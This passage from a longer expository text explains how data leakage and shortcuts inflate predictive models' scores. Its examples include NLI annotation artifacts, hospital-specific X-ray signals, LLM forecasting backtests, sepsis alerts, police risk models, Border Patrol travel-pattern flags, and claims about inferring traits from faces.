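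Joint preparation had almost no effect here but ruined the civil war results, because the program in the civil war papers used the test cases' labels. Rescaling a feature uses no labels. *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (2026) supports this explanation with tests on eight datasets. The largest average rise in AUC came from target encoding, which replaces a category with the average label of its members. The rise was 0.024, a rough estimate with a 95% interval from 0.006 to 0.049. If the company replaced each department's name with the share of its records labeled as thefts, and included the test records in that share, each test record's label would affect one of the features used to predict it.

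### Removing part of the input

An auditor can also look for a shortcut with a partial-input test, which involves deleting the part of the input that the task depends on and training a model on the rest. If the model does much better than guessing, it can get some of the dataset's answers right without the information it should need.

The best-known example concerns pairs of sentences, a premise followed by a hypothesis, like those used to test UNMASK. Researchers built two large datasets, SNLI and MultiNLI, by showing paid workers a premise and asking them to write one hypothesis for each label (entailment, contradiction and neutral). In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) suspected that the workers had fallen into habits. Adding "not" is often the easiest way to contradict a sentence. For example, the contradiction written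 for a premise about a woman selling bamboo sticks was "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks."

"Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data" describes a simple classifier trained on the hypotheses without their premises, using only single words and pairs of neighbouring words. It chose the correct label for 67% of the examples in SNLI and 53% in MultiNLI. Always choosing the most common label would have been right about 35% of the time.

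The researchers then divided the test questions into "easy" ones, which this classifier got right, and "hard" ones, which it got wrong, and looked at how models that read both sentences had done. The best of the three models on SNLI was right 86.8% of the time overall, 93.4% on the easy questions and 72.7% on the hard ones. The headline figure therefore overstated its ability to compare sentences. But 72.7% is far above guessing, so the model had probably learned more than the workers' habits. (Other shortcuts may remain among the hard questions, since a single simple classifier decided which ones were hard.)

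Some other natural language inference datasets have the same problem as SNLI. *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019) summarises 2018 results from Poliak and colleagues, who used the hypothesis alone to predict labels and did better than always guessing the most common label in six of ten datasets. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found similar artifacts in hypotheses written by language models. A classifier trained on one language model's hypotheses did better on those of other language models than on those written by people, so different language models may produce the same artifacts.

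A dataset can pass a partial-input test and still contain a shortcut, because the shortcut can involve both parts of the input. For example, two sentences that share many words are more likely to be labelled as an implication, but a model that sees only one of them can't detect the overlap. The company could run the test by deleting every action from its logs and keeping only each log's length, server and month. If a model could still identify the thieves with an AUC of 0.90, the company would know that its labels were linked to the way it kept records.

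### Testing at another hospital

An auditor who tests a model on only part of its input can find a shortcut only if that part contains it. Testing the model at another site can reveal shortcuts that nobody has thought of, provided they don't exist there too.

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) tested whether a network could detect pneumonia in X-rays from a hospital system it wasn't trained on. They used about 158,000 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. A network trained on images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) reached an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those two sources. Its AUC was 0.815 on images from Indiana University's network.

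The network could exploit a large difference between the two sources. About 34% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of the NIH images. The researchers found that a network could tell which hospital system an image came from almost without error. That alone would give a high score. The dataset contained about 42,400 images from Mount Sinai and 112,100 from the NIH, so roughly 92% of all pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai, but only 20% of the other images did. A model that recognised nothing except the hospital would have an AUC of

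0.5 + (0.92 − 0.20)/2 = 0.86

Recognising the hospital doesn't help a model at a single new hospital, because every image comes from the same place. Kapoor and Narayanan cite this study as an example of a test set that doesn't represent the situation of interest. Zech and colleagues compared performance at a familiar and an unfamiliar hospital system five times, and it was significantly worse at the unfamiliar one in only three of those comparisons.

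Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers often collected images of infected patients from one source and of other patients from another. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2021), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee trained networks on such data. Their AUC was above 0.99 on held-out images from the same sources, but only about 0.70 to 0.76 on images from other hospitals. Heat maps and artificially altered images suggested that, as with the knee X-rays, the networks relied partly on features unrelated to the disease: the letters that mark the left or right side of the body, the edges of the image, and the patient's position.

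A model can fail at a new hospital without having used a shortcut. The patients there may be younger or less ill, or the doctors may define pneumonia differently. DeGrave and colleagues had a stronger case for a shortcut because they had evidence about which parts of the image mattered, as well as the drop in performance.

Some tests presented as external validation include patients from the model's training data. *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks* (2026) compared the patients in training and test data for models that answer questions about tissue samples. On two benchmarks, the highest reported accuracies came from models whose training data included over 90% of the test patients. Several teams had presented results on one of these benchmarks as external validation. The paper cautions that comparisons between benchmarks can't separate the effect of the overlap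 from differences in difficulty. Vásquez-Venegas, Wu and colleagues (2024) reviewed research on shortcuts in medical imaging and concluded that most current studies neither test for them nor report them.

### A signal that holds up elsewhere

In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from medical images alone. Doctors can't tell a patient's race from an X-ray, but the networks could, with an AUC between 0.91 and 0.99 on chest X-rays and other X-rays. The AUC stayed high when the researchers tested the networks on data from other hospitals.

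The researchers looked for an explanation of how the networks predicted race from medical images and didn't find one. Body mass index predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55, and the patients' diseases predicted it with an AUC of 0.61. The networks could still predict race from images filtered so heavily that people couldn't make out any anatomy.

The tests at other hospitals rule out the simplest kind of artifact, such as one clinic's marker. They don't identify the signal, which could be in the patients' bodies or in some way of taking or processing X-rays that many hospitals share. The study also shows only that the signal is available to a network trained to diagnose pneumonia, not that the network uses it. If the diagnosis in the training data varied with race for reasons unrelated to the disease, the network could learn that link, and a test at another hospital with the same link wouldn't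 reveal that it had.

The company faces the same limit if it tests its theft model at a subsidiary with its own logging system. A good result would make it unlikely that the model relies on a quirk of the original logging system. But people resign at the subsidiary too, so a model that only detects resignations would also pass.

### Predicting events that have already happened

A forecasting model needs to be tested on later dates rather than on other places. Splitting the data strictly by date can itself change the outcome of a comparison between models. Wang's civil war study had tested models on randomly chosen years. When Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the missing values and also tested only on later years, the best complex model's score fell from 0.82 to 0.77, while the best logistic regression's fell only from 0.81 to 0.80.

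Separating test data from training data is much harder with language models, because nobody can list everything they were trained on. In a backtest, a researcher asks a model to make a forecast, as of a past date, about an event whose outcome is now known. The model may have read about that outcome in training. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) describe several ways the outcome can reach the model.

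A backtest question may give away its own answer. Suppose that someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100, and the question was used in a 2025 backtest. She would not have turned 100 until 2026, so the question could be graded in 2025 only if she had already died. A model can therefore infer that the answer is no from the fact that it is being backtested in 2025. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one dataset and at least 10% in another had answers that could be deduced in a similar way.

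Questions that researchers write from news reports after the event have a related flaw. One such question was whether somebody would find a body in a rubbish bin on a particular block in Detroit. Hardly anyone would think to ask this before it happened, so the question itself suggests that the answer is yes. Even weak classifiers correctly answered over 80% of the yes-or-no questions in the dataset that included it.

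A search engine can also leak later information into a forecast. Many forecasting systems search the web with a filter meant to exclude pages published after the forecast date. The filter misses some later information because publishers update old pages without changing the date. Paleka and colleagues searched for pages from before October 2024 about Nihon Hidankyo, a Japanese organisation, and found one dated January 2024 that mentioned its Nobel Peace Prize, announced in October. The ranking of the results can reflect later events even when every page is old. A search for "wuhan" limited to before December 2018 prominently returned pages about the city's virology institute, which became famous only with the pandemic.

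Finally, a model's official training cutoff doesn't guarantee that its training data contains nothing later. A version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 normally answered that it had no information about a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that year. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November. They acknowledge that this may have been a guess, since in October the press had already discussed a November visit.

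### Measuring how much a model remembers

Researchers usually check whether a model has memorized outcomes by comparing its forecasts of events before and after its training cutoff. They suspect leakage if the model did much better on the earlier events. Zhang and Stadie (2026) show in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* that this check is unreliable.

Researchers gave five leading models only questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's training cutoff, so that no answer could be in the training data. They scored the forecasts with the Brier score, (P − Y)², where P is the forecast probability and Y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better: a forecast of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. They then split the questions into an earlier and a later half. Four of the five models did significantly better on the earlier half,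 a difference that the usual check would count as leakage.

These models had a legitimate advantage, because a model knows more about the situation just before an event if the event comes soon after its cutoff. Zhang and Stadie call this recency, and prove that it can't be distinguished from memory of the outcome using forecasts and outcomes alone. Suppose a model has an average Brier score of 0.15 on events before its cutoff. Without memory, it might have scored anywhere from 0.15 to 1, the worst possible score, so memory might have improved its score by anything from 0 to 0.85. Testing the model on more questions would give a more precise estimate of the 0.15 but wouldn't narrow this range.

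Even a faint memory can have a large effect. Zhang and Stadie assume that memory moves a forecast part of the way from its honest value to the true outcome:

P = (1 − w) × honest forecast + w × outcome

The weight w ranges from 0, where the forecast uses no memory of the outcome, to 1, where it equals the outcome. Memory multiplies the error by 1 − w and the Brier score by (1 − w)². Suppose the forecast without memory for an event that happened was 0.4, giving a Brier score of 0.36. With w = 0.5, the forecast becomes 0.7 and the score falls by three quarters, to 0.09. The score falls most for surprising events, where the forecast without memory would have been far off.

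To measure memory, a researcher needs information from outside the backtest. One way is to look for a sudden rise in the Brier score at the training cutoff, which indicates memory because knowledge of outcomes should stop there, while knowledge of the general situation should fade gradually. The rise may be too small to detect if the web takes months to describe an event fully.

Auditors can also compare the suspect model with one whose cutoff came before all the events. Suppose the suspect model scores 0.12 before its own cutoff and 0.20 after it, while the older model scores 0.18 and 0.21 on the same two groups of questions. Scores worsened by 0.08 for the suspect model and 0.03 for the older one. The difference, 0.05, is the estimated effect of memory, so the suspect model's adjusted score on the earlier events is 0.17. This works only if recency affects both models equally. If the older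 model is too weak to benefit from recent knowledge, the estimated effect of memory will include the suspect model's benefit from recency.

In tests on pairs of models, these methods detected planted leakage and found none in clean models. Among the leading models, Zhang and Stadie found one sign of leakage at a cutoff. They found no significant leakage at the cutoffs they tested in five models that would have looked suspicious under the usual check, though they could have missed small effects.

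### Memory in economic forecasts

*Reading or Remembering?* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) examines economists' use of language models to analyze statements by the committee that sets American interest rates and to help estimate economic growth. A model given a statement from 2021 may have been trained on later text reporting that inflation rose in 2022.

In a form of partial-input test, the researchers gave models only a date and asked whether growth in that quarter was above or below 2%. To see how models would score without memory of the outcomes, they tested some trained only on text from before a fixed date, so the answers could not have been in the training data. One of these scored an AUC of about 0.64, above the 0.5 that might be expected, because its general predictions for particular dates and periods happened to match the outcomes. On whether the committee had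 raised or lowered rates on a given date, a model trained without access to the answer scored 0.79.

A score above 0.5 therefore doesn't by itself show memory. But six of seven modern models beat the main memory-free model on the growth question, even after a correction for the number of comparisons. They seemed to have memorized which years had strong growth, but the data couldn't show whether they had memorized individual quarters.

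Arunkumar and colleagues then tested whether this memory improved estimates of growth. They compared estimates for 50 quarters between 2012 and 2024, made with and without models that might remember the outcomes. The differences were a few percent of the typical error, and their direction depended on whether the researchers left out 2020 or 2021. But a difference had to be at least 8.8% to 13.1%, depending on the model, for the comparison to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

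A rough calculation shows that finding no difference is only weak evidence that memory doesn't matter. If the comparison detects a difference of 8.8% in 80% of studies at the usual 5% threshold, its standard error is about 3.1%. It would then miss a real difference of 3% in about 84% of studies. If there were no difference at all, 95% of studies would find none, so the likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.84, or about 1.1. Arunkumar and colleagues conclude that auditors should test for memory directly instead of looking for its effect on forecasts.

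### Forecasts registered in advance

None of these methods is necessary if the event hasn't happened yet. The forecaster records a probability, the exact question and the rule for deciding the answer, then waits for the outcome. It can't be in the training data, the search results or the wording of the question, because it doesn't exist yet. Paleka and colleagues call this kind of test the gold standard, although it can take months or years. Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026) also recommend live tests in their survey of forecasting systems, *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*.

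The forecaster must publish every registered forecast. Otherwise someone could register a thousand and show only the best, as with the trading strategies that looked good by luck.

The Forecasting Research Institute uses ForecastBench to test how well models and people predict events that haven't happened yet. In October 2025, it reported an adjusted Brier score of 0.081 for superforecasters, people with exceptional records of accurate prediction, and 0.101 for GPT-4.5, the best language model then. By extending the trend in a straight line, the institute projected that models would match superforecasters in late 2026. Developers have since released much stronger models, so the 2025 gap is poor evidence of how the best systems perform now. The results do show that language models could make useful forecasts of events they had not read about, though they were less accurate than the best people.

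A good result in a live test may still not reflect independent skill. Many questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on the answers, so a model may copy the market's probability. Paleka and colleagues also describe how a forecaster could gamble. Suppose 100 questions all depend on which of two equally likely candidates wins an election. An honest forecaster answers 0.5 each time and gets a Brier score of 0.25. A gambler who answers as if one candidate were certain to win has an even chance of a perfect score, 0, or the worst possible score, 1. With enough gamblers, one will beat every honest forecaster. The remedy is to ask about many unrelated events.

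A live test also can't show why a model succeeds. Registering predictions in advance keeps future information out of them, but a model can still pass by using a shortcut that persists. For example, if the company keeps detailed logs only for suspects, a model that relies on the length of the log will still predict thefts next month.

The company could record its model's scores today and compare them with what it learns over the next six months. It would have to hide the scores from its theft investigators, who would otherwise look hardest at the employees with high scores and find more thefts among them. Xu and colleagues list such feedback between forecasts and outcomes as an open problem for forecasting systems. Even a small test could then be informative. If ten employees score 0.97 and the scores are calibrated for the company's real workforce, there is a 97% chance that at least nine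 will turn out to be thieves. If the true probability for each is instead the base-rate-corrected 3.1%, there is a 96% chance that at most one will.

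## Field evidence: systems that score what people intend

Hospitals, police forces and border agencies have scored people for years, so researchers and journalists can compare the scores with later events. A high score might support any of these claims about Keller:

- Elevated risk: people with logs like hers steal more often than other staff.
- A present plan: she now intends to take the files.
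- A future act: she will take the files.

Suppose 1,000 employees have a week like Keller's, and 50 of them are planning a theft. Twenty of the planners go through with it, and 11 other employees steal on impulse. The risk of theft in this group is 3.1%, which is 31 times the base rate of one in 1,000. Yet 95% of the group have no plan, and 30 of the 50 planners never act. A calibrated model with only these logs would return 0.031 for all 1,000 people, because nothing in the logs separates the planners from the rest.

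### Doctors' suspicions in health records

Doctors' intentions, not patients', shape the data in hospital records. A doctor who suspects a dangerous infection orders tests, and the order enters the record before anyone knows the result.

Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, studied 272 common laboratory tests in the records of all 669,452 patients treated at two Boston hospitals in one year. For 233 of the tests, the mere presence of an order was associated with the patient's odds of survival. The timing of the order predicted survival more accurately than the test result did for 118 of the 174 tests where the study compared them.

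*Machine learning for patient risk stratification* (Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues, 2021) reports that patients with an abnormal white blood cell count are more likely, on average, to survive three years than patients with a normal count from a test at an unusual hour. Staff collect most routine samples early in the morning, so a doctor who orders a count in the middle of the night is probably worried about something, and her reasons may be more serious than an abnormal count.

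Researchers can mistake these habits for biology. *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine* describes a daily rhythm in the blood sugar of critically ill patients, which researchers first attributed to the body clock. Later work traced the rhythm at least partly to more frequent testing of sicker patients. Suppose blood sugar is always 8 in stable patients and always 11 in very sick ones. If the very sick patients supply 10% of the morning samples and half of the night samples, the average is 8.3 in the morning and 9.5 at night, even though nobody's blood sugar has changed.

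Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues tested how well a model could do with little more than these traces. They trained networks on billing records from almost 43 million stays at 973 American hospitals. The records list what staff did on the first day, such as ordering a test for heart damage, but contain no test results. The researchers compared their AUCs with the best published results for models that used full medical records:

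| Prediction | First-day billing records | Full medical records |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Stay of seven days or more | 0.82 | 0.86 |

The billing models came close to the full-record models' AUC without using any measurements of the patient's body. The comparison is rough, because the full-record models covered only two hospitals and had 24 hours of data, while a billing model had only half an hour of data on a patient who arrived at 11:30 p.m. The billing models also got much of their accuracy from demographic details and information about the hospital, so doctors' actions explain only part of the 0.89. A similar AUC also doesn't prove that the full-record models rely on the same traces.

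A model that scores what doctors intend can mislead those same doctors. Suppose a doctor thinks there is a 20% chance of a blood clot and orders a scan. The model returns a high risk because of the order. She treats this as independent evidence with a likelihood ratio of 5, which raises her odds from 1:4 to 5:4, a probability of 56%. But the high risk reflects only her own suspicion, so the correct figure is still 20%. If the scan then comes back clear, she may rule out the clot while the model still returns a high risk because she ordered the scan.

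Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues also see a use for models of doctors' behaviour. If a model based on a doctor's actions predicts a low risk but a model based on the scan itself predicts a high one, somebody should look at the scan again. Developers can also measure how much a model depends on the choice of tests, as *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* does with control analyses.

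### Sepsis alerts before and after doctors act

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to an infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a maker of medical records software, released a model that warns hospital staff of sepsis, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested a sepsis prediction model on 77,582 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. The model produced a new score every 20 minutes, and the researchers took the highest one before a cut-off. They then moved the cut-off earlier, first to when the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis, and then to the first sign that a doctor suspected it, which could be an order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test.

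| Scores included | AUC | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Until the patient left hospital | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Until the patient met the criteria | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Until a doctor first acted | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

Sepsis occurred in 4.9% of the stays, so picking patients at random would have matched the precision in the last row. The model did well only when it could use what doctors had already done. In 85% of the sepsis cases, doctors had acted before the patient met the criteria, so even the middle row includes many scores made after a doctor already suspected sepsis.

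Jenna Wiens, one of the researchers, said in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) that she suspects some of the model's input data encode doctors' suspicions, perhaps unintentionally. Epic's spokesperson replied in Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds* that other organisations had used the same model in different workflows and had published evidence that it benefited patients. The model could benefit patients even if it only repeats suspicions, because an alert might prompt a busy team to act on a suspicion sooner. But the alerts often came too late for that in two county emergency departments, where *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* found a median lead time of zero minutes before the onset of sepsis.

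Epic released a revised model in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and from 0.80 to 0.90 when the researchers also excluded scores that came after a doctor had acted. The small drop suggests that the revised model mostly detects something other than doctors' orders. It also suggests that a lack of early data doesn't fully explain the original model's failure, although the two studies defined sepsis differently.

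The revised model still raises many false alarms. At a threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases, its precision was between 13% and 26%. Those figures are based on one prediction per hospital stay. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) counted every score separately in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, and the AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.62 and the precision from 14.5% to 4%. As of August 2025, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the original model.

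The result of such a test depends on which action counts as the first sign of suspicion. For one definition of sepsis, the model in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* did no worse on scores from before doctors ordered blood cultures and antibiotics, but its AUC fell to 0.75 on scores from before the first lactate test. Suspicion may also start before any order, such as when a nurse calls a doctor because the patient looks ill.

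Keller's employer could run the same test on its known thieves by scoring each one only on log entries from before anyone raised a concern. If their scores became high only after a manager had asked for detailed logging, the scores would reflect the manager's suspicion.

### Risk scores in Avon and Somerset

Doctors usually find out within days whether a patient has sepsis. Police forces that score people often wait much longer to learn the outcome, and may never learn it.

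Wilding and Burgess, in *Police built a sprawling crime-prediction machine. Some results couldn’t be trusted*, describe one such programme in the west of England. Their investigation, which Liberty Investigates and WIRED published in June 2026, found that Avon and Somerset Police had created at least 23 predictive models. Some estimated who would commit burglary or miss a court date, and others who would go missing or suffer domestic abuse. (Liberty, the parent organisation of Liberty Investigates, supports a resident who is preparing a legal challenge to the force.)

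Officials had serious reasons for trying this. The force had lost much of its budget, and an official report had criticised its failure to protect some victims of domestic abuse. Gary Davies, who led the joint team of police and Bristol City Council staff, argued that each agency had only some of the relevant information. A school might record that a child was missing more classes, while the police knew that the child had recently witnessed domestic abuse.

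Suppose 1% of children need help, a growing absence record has a likelihood ratio of 3, and witnessing abuse has a ratio of 4. If the two signs are independent, the combined ratio is 12, and a child with both signs has an 11% chance of needing help. If both signs partly reflect the same cause, such as poverty, that chance is lower. Researchers at Cardiff University warned in 2018 that the variables in such systems could act as proxies for poverty.

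The team built models to find children at risk of sexual or criminal exploitation. The sexual exploitation model drew on anonymised records of about 1,000 children known to have suffered abuse. According to The Bristol Cable's *Bristol data tools risked wrongly flagging victims and suspects*, social workers used the models to decide which children to help first, and police used them to look for potential abusers. Davies recalls that most of the highest scores went to children social workers already knew, so the models, like the original sepsis alerts, mainly flagged what professionals had already noticed.

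The force later wanted to use the same method across five council areas but could not get data from the other councils, so it stopped using Bristol's data and relied on its own. That data covered crimes but not school absence or housing. Staff then found that children they knew to be vulnerable were missing from the results, and that some recent victims of sexual offences scored lower than burglars. By June 2023 the council had stopped using both models, which its staff had called "not fit for operational use". The consultancy Social Finance, which reviewed the project for the councils, could not test the models because nobody could find their source code.

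According to the same review, the underlying database was useful and could help families get support faster. Davies says his staff never relied on the scores, and the council says analytics never replaced professional judgement. If so, the scores had little effect, good or bad, but missing records make these claims impossible to check.

The force released more than 36,000 performance scores from 2017 to 2024 for 13 of the models. Eticas, an auditing firm, reviewed them for the journalists and concluded that most of the models had low precision. A burglary model's precision stayed below 10% for more than three years, meaning that fewer than one in ten of the people it flagged went on to offend, according to the data. The force says it never deployed this model and that an automated audit kept scoring an old file. If so, no officer acted on these flags, but the figures still show how poorly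 a model can predict who will commit burglary.

### Reading the offender model's figures

Avon and Somerset Police still uses a model that estimates the risk of reoffending. Its *Predictive Data Science Models* (2025) gives the model's accuracy as 99.2%, its precision as 75.5% and its recall as 33.9%. About three in four of the people the model flags go on to reoffend, but it flags only about one in three of the people who reoffend.

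The force says it has no record of the underlying counts, but these three figures determine their proportions. In a group of 100,000 people, they would be:

| | Reoffend | Do not reoffend |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 331 | 107 |
| Not flagged | 645 | 98,917 |

Because so few people reoffend, a program that flagged nobody would be 99.0% accurate. The precision is more informative, because a flagged person is about 77 times as likely to reoffend as the average member of the group.

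The force also reports a Matthews correlation coefficient of 0.71 for this model. This measure combines the counts of true and false positives and negatives into one number, where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. It can never be higher than the square root of precision times recall, which here is √(0.755 × 0.339) = 0.51. The published figures therefore can't all describe the same set of predictions, and outsiders can't tell which to trust.

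The force's list also includes a model of violent reoffending by adults with a precision of 98% and a recall of 99.6%, while the equivalent model for children has 73% and 38%. Almost perfect forecasts of human violence are implausible. Leakage may explain the adult figures, for example if the input already contained a record of the offence the model was supposed to predict.

Even correct figures would cover only offences known to the police, and officers, like the company's theft investigators, may find more offences among the people they watch most closely. Accurate scores would also support only a claim of elevated risk. A man with ten theft convictions may be very likely to steal again this year without planning to today.

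The force told the journalists that subject experts review each model before use, and that it updates or switches off models with problems. It also gave them a screenshot of a check showing no significant difference between the average scores of white people and people of colour. As Eticas pointed out, comparing average scores doesn't test for discriminatory outcomes. Two groups could have the same average score even if 80% of the flags were correct in one group and 40% in the other.

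### Suspicious journeys

The US Border Patrol also looks for signs of crime in patterns of ordinary behaviour. The Associated Press investigation *Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with ‘suspicious’ travel patterns* (Tau and Burke, 2025) describes a network of cameras that record number plates far into the country's interior. An algorithm flags vehicles based on their origin, destination and route. Agents may then ask local police to stop the car, and the police cite a minor offence such as speeding.

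The algorithm's inputs are only partly public. Former officials told the reporters that the agency looks for abnormal routes and for drivers who avoid checkpoints. Agents have also treated rental cars, back roads and short trips to the border region as suspicious. The reporters could not find out how the algorithm defines a short trip or an abnormal route.

Alek Schott's trip in 2022 met several of these criteria. He drove from Houston to a town near the Mexican border, stayed overnight, met a colleague and went to a business meeting. Sheriff's deputies stopped him at the Border Patrol's request, kept him at the roadside for more than an hour, searched his car and found nothing. In another case, police arrested a delivery driver who was carrying thousands of dollars in cash. His employer explained that the money came from customers, and prosecutors brought no charges.

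The agency's parent body, Customs and Border Protection, replied that it uses number plate readers to identify threats and disrupt criminal networks. It said strict policies, federal law and the Constitution govern their use, and that it keeps operational details secret for national security reasons. Secrecy has a purpose, since smugglers who knew the criteria could choose other routes. But the agency could publish its error rates without revealing the criteria.

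The public doesn't know how many drivers the program flags, how many of them the police stop, or how often a search finds contraband. A former agent claimed a success rate of 85% once he had learned which patterns to look for. A former official from another region knew of no successful seizures that relied on travel patterns alone. The deputy who stopped Schott said after the search that "nine times out of 10, this is what happens", which Schott's lawyers take to mean most searches find nothing.

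These accounts may all be accurate. Suppose one skilled agent chose 20 cars and found contraband in 17, a rate of 85%, while his colleagues chose 1,000 cars and found it in 100, a rate of 10%. The rate for the whole program would be about 11.5%. To judge the algorithm, the agency would also need to search some cars chosen at random, because police who stop enough cars will find drugs in some of them without any prediction.

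In September 2026, 404 Media's *A Secretive DHS ‘Predictive Policing’ Unit is Analyzing Americans’ Financial Habits* reported that Border Patrol units also analyse financial activity. After one unit passed on information about Kyle Olson, police in Montana stopped him, supposedly because something obscured his number plate. They found cannabis and charged him with possession and driving under the influence. In WVIA's *A look at the secretive unit inside Department of Homeland Security* (2026), an interview with the 404 Media reporter Joseph Cox, the presenter objected that the prediction had worked. Cox agreed that this was a fair point but said the program had also led to searches of innocent people, such as the driver in Texas.

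A Border Patrol agent wrote that Olson's finances showed patterns common in the illegal drug trade, but his legal job could have produced the same patterns. According to The New Republic's *Secret DHS Unit Pulling People Over Based on Their Financial Data*, Olson worked at a licensed cannabis farm in California and was taking products from his job home to Wisconsin. The search found cannabis, but one search doesn't show how many other people with similar finances were carrying nothing.

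A federal court in Oklahoma considered similar signs in 2026, in a case that didn't involve the Border Patrol. Police1's *When a license plate search becomes a tracking search* describes how a deputy looked up a month of a driver's movements, stopped her for following another car too closely, and held her to wait for a drug-sniffing dog. Police found a large amount of methamphetamine, but the judge ruled that her rental car, nervousness, smoking and unusual travel plans did not sufficiently distinguish her from innocent travellers. In evidential terms, the likelihood ratio of these signs was too low to justify holding her, and the later discovery did not change what the deputy had known at the time. The judge also ruled that searching her past movements without a warrant was unconstitutional. *Lawmakers question legality of Border Patrol license plate reader program* (Tau and Burke, 2025)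 reports that members of Congress have raised the same constitutional concern about the Border Patrol's program.

A quick trip to the border may slightly raise the probability that a driver is smuggling. Evidence of a plan would have to be more specific, such as a message arranging a delivery or a route that changes whenever a checkpoint moves.

### Suicide and self-harm

Suicide prediction is a different kind of problem because its purpose is to help the person. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) combined 53 studies covering more than 35 million medical records and almost 250,000 cases of suicide or hospital-treated self-harm.

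The algorithms classified more than half of the people who later harmed themselves or died by suicide as low risk. Of the people they classified as high risk, about 6% died by suicide, and fewer than 20% returned to health services after harming themselves. Spittal and colleagues concluded that they predicted no better than older questionnaires, and that the evidence did not justify using the algorithms to decide who receives treatment.

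Successful treatment may explain some of the apparent false alarms. If a clinic treats everyone with a high score and the treatment works, some people who would have died survive, and their high scores are counted as errors. Treatment is less likely to explain the missed cases, since a low score gives nobody a reason to offer extra help.

A score based on past diagnoses and prescriptions can place someone in a low-risk or high-risk group for suicide, but it can't reveal whether they have suicidal thoughts or a plan today. A clinician can ask them. Even a person who has a plan may never carry it out, especially if somebody helps in time.

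### Claims about faces

Some researchers have tried to infer hidden characteristics from photographs of faces. In *Automated Inference on Criminality Using Face Images* (2016), Wu and Zhang trained classifiers on 1,856 identity photographs of Chinese men, 730 of whom they classed as criminals. Their best classifier was right about 90% of the time.

Agüera y Arcas, Mitchell and Todorov objected in *Physiognomy's New Clothes* (2017) that the photographs of the two groups came from different sources. In the published examples, the men classed as non-criminals wore white collars and seemed to be smiling slightly. Wu and Zhang responded that critics had misrepresented their aims and that they intended the work only for academic discussion. To settle the scientific question, researchers would need photographs of both groups from the same source, taken under the same conditions.

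Even such photographs would not rule out bias by police and courts. If they treat men with certain faces more harshly, those men will have more convictions, and a classifier could learn to reproduce the authorities' suspicions, much as the original sepsis model reproduced doctors' judgement. Since a face looks much the same before, during and after a crime, it could at most indicate elevated risk.

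Wang and Kosinski (2018) made a similar claim about sexual orientation, using photographs from a dating website. Given one photograph of a gay man and one of a heterosexual man, their classifier correctly identified the gay man 81% of the time, and they argued that the result fitted a theory about hormones before birth. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues replied that the classifier might instead be detecting glasses, make-up, facial hair and the angle from which people photograph themselves.

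Leuner (2019) tested this in *A Replication Study*, with new photographs from dating websites. His models could also predict orientation, and deliberate changes to make-up, glasses, facial hair or head angle did not alter their predictions, which counts against the simplest version of the objection. But a model given only heavily blurred images also did better than guessing, so brightness and colour carried some of the information. Leuner concluded that the photographs contain a signal, but that his results don't show how much of it comes from face shape and how much from grooming, presentation and lifestyle.

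### What EU law prohibits

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, forbids some of these uses. Since February 2025, Article 5 has banned AI systems that assess or predict the risk that a person will commit a crime, if they do so solely by profiling the person or assessing personality traits and characteristics. The Act's preamble gives examples of such characteristics, including nationality, place of birth, number of children, level of debt and type of car. Article 5 also bans systems that use biometric data, such as images of faces, to infer a person's sexual orientation.

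The ban on crime prediction exempts systems that support a human assessment of whether someone was involved in a crime, provided that assessment already rests on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity. The preamble also allows tools that don't profile individuals, such as those that use known trafficking routes to predict where customs officers might find drugs.

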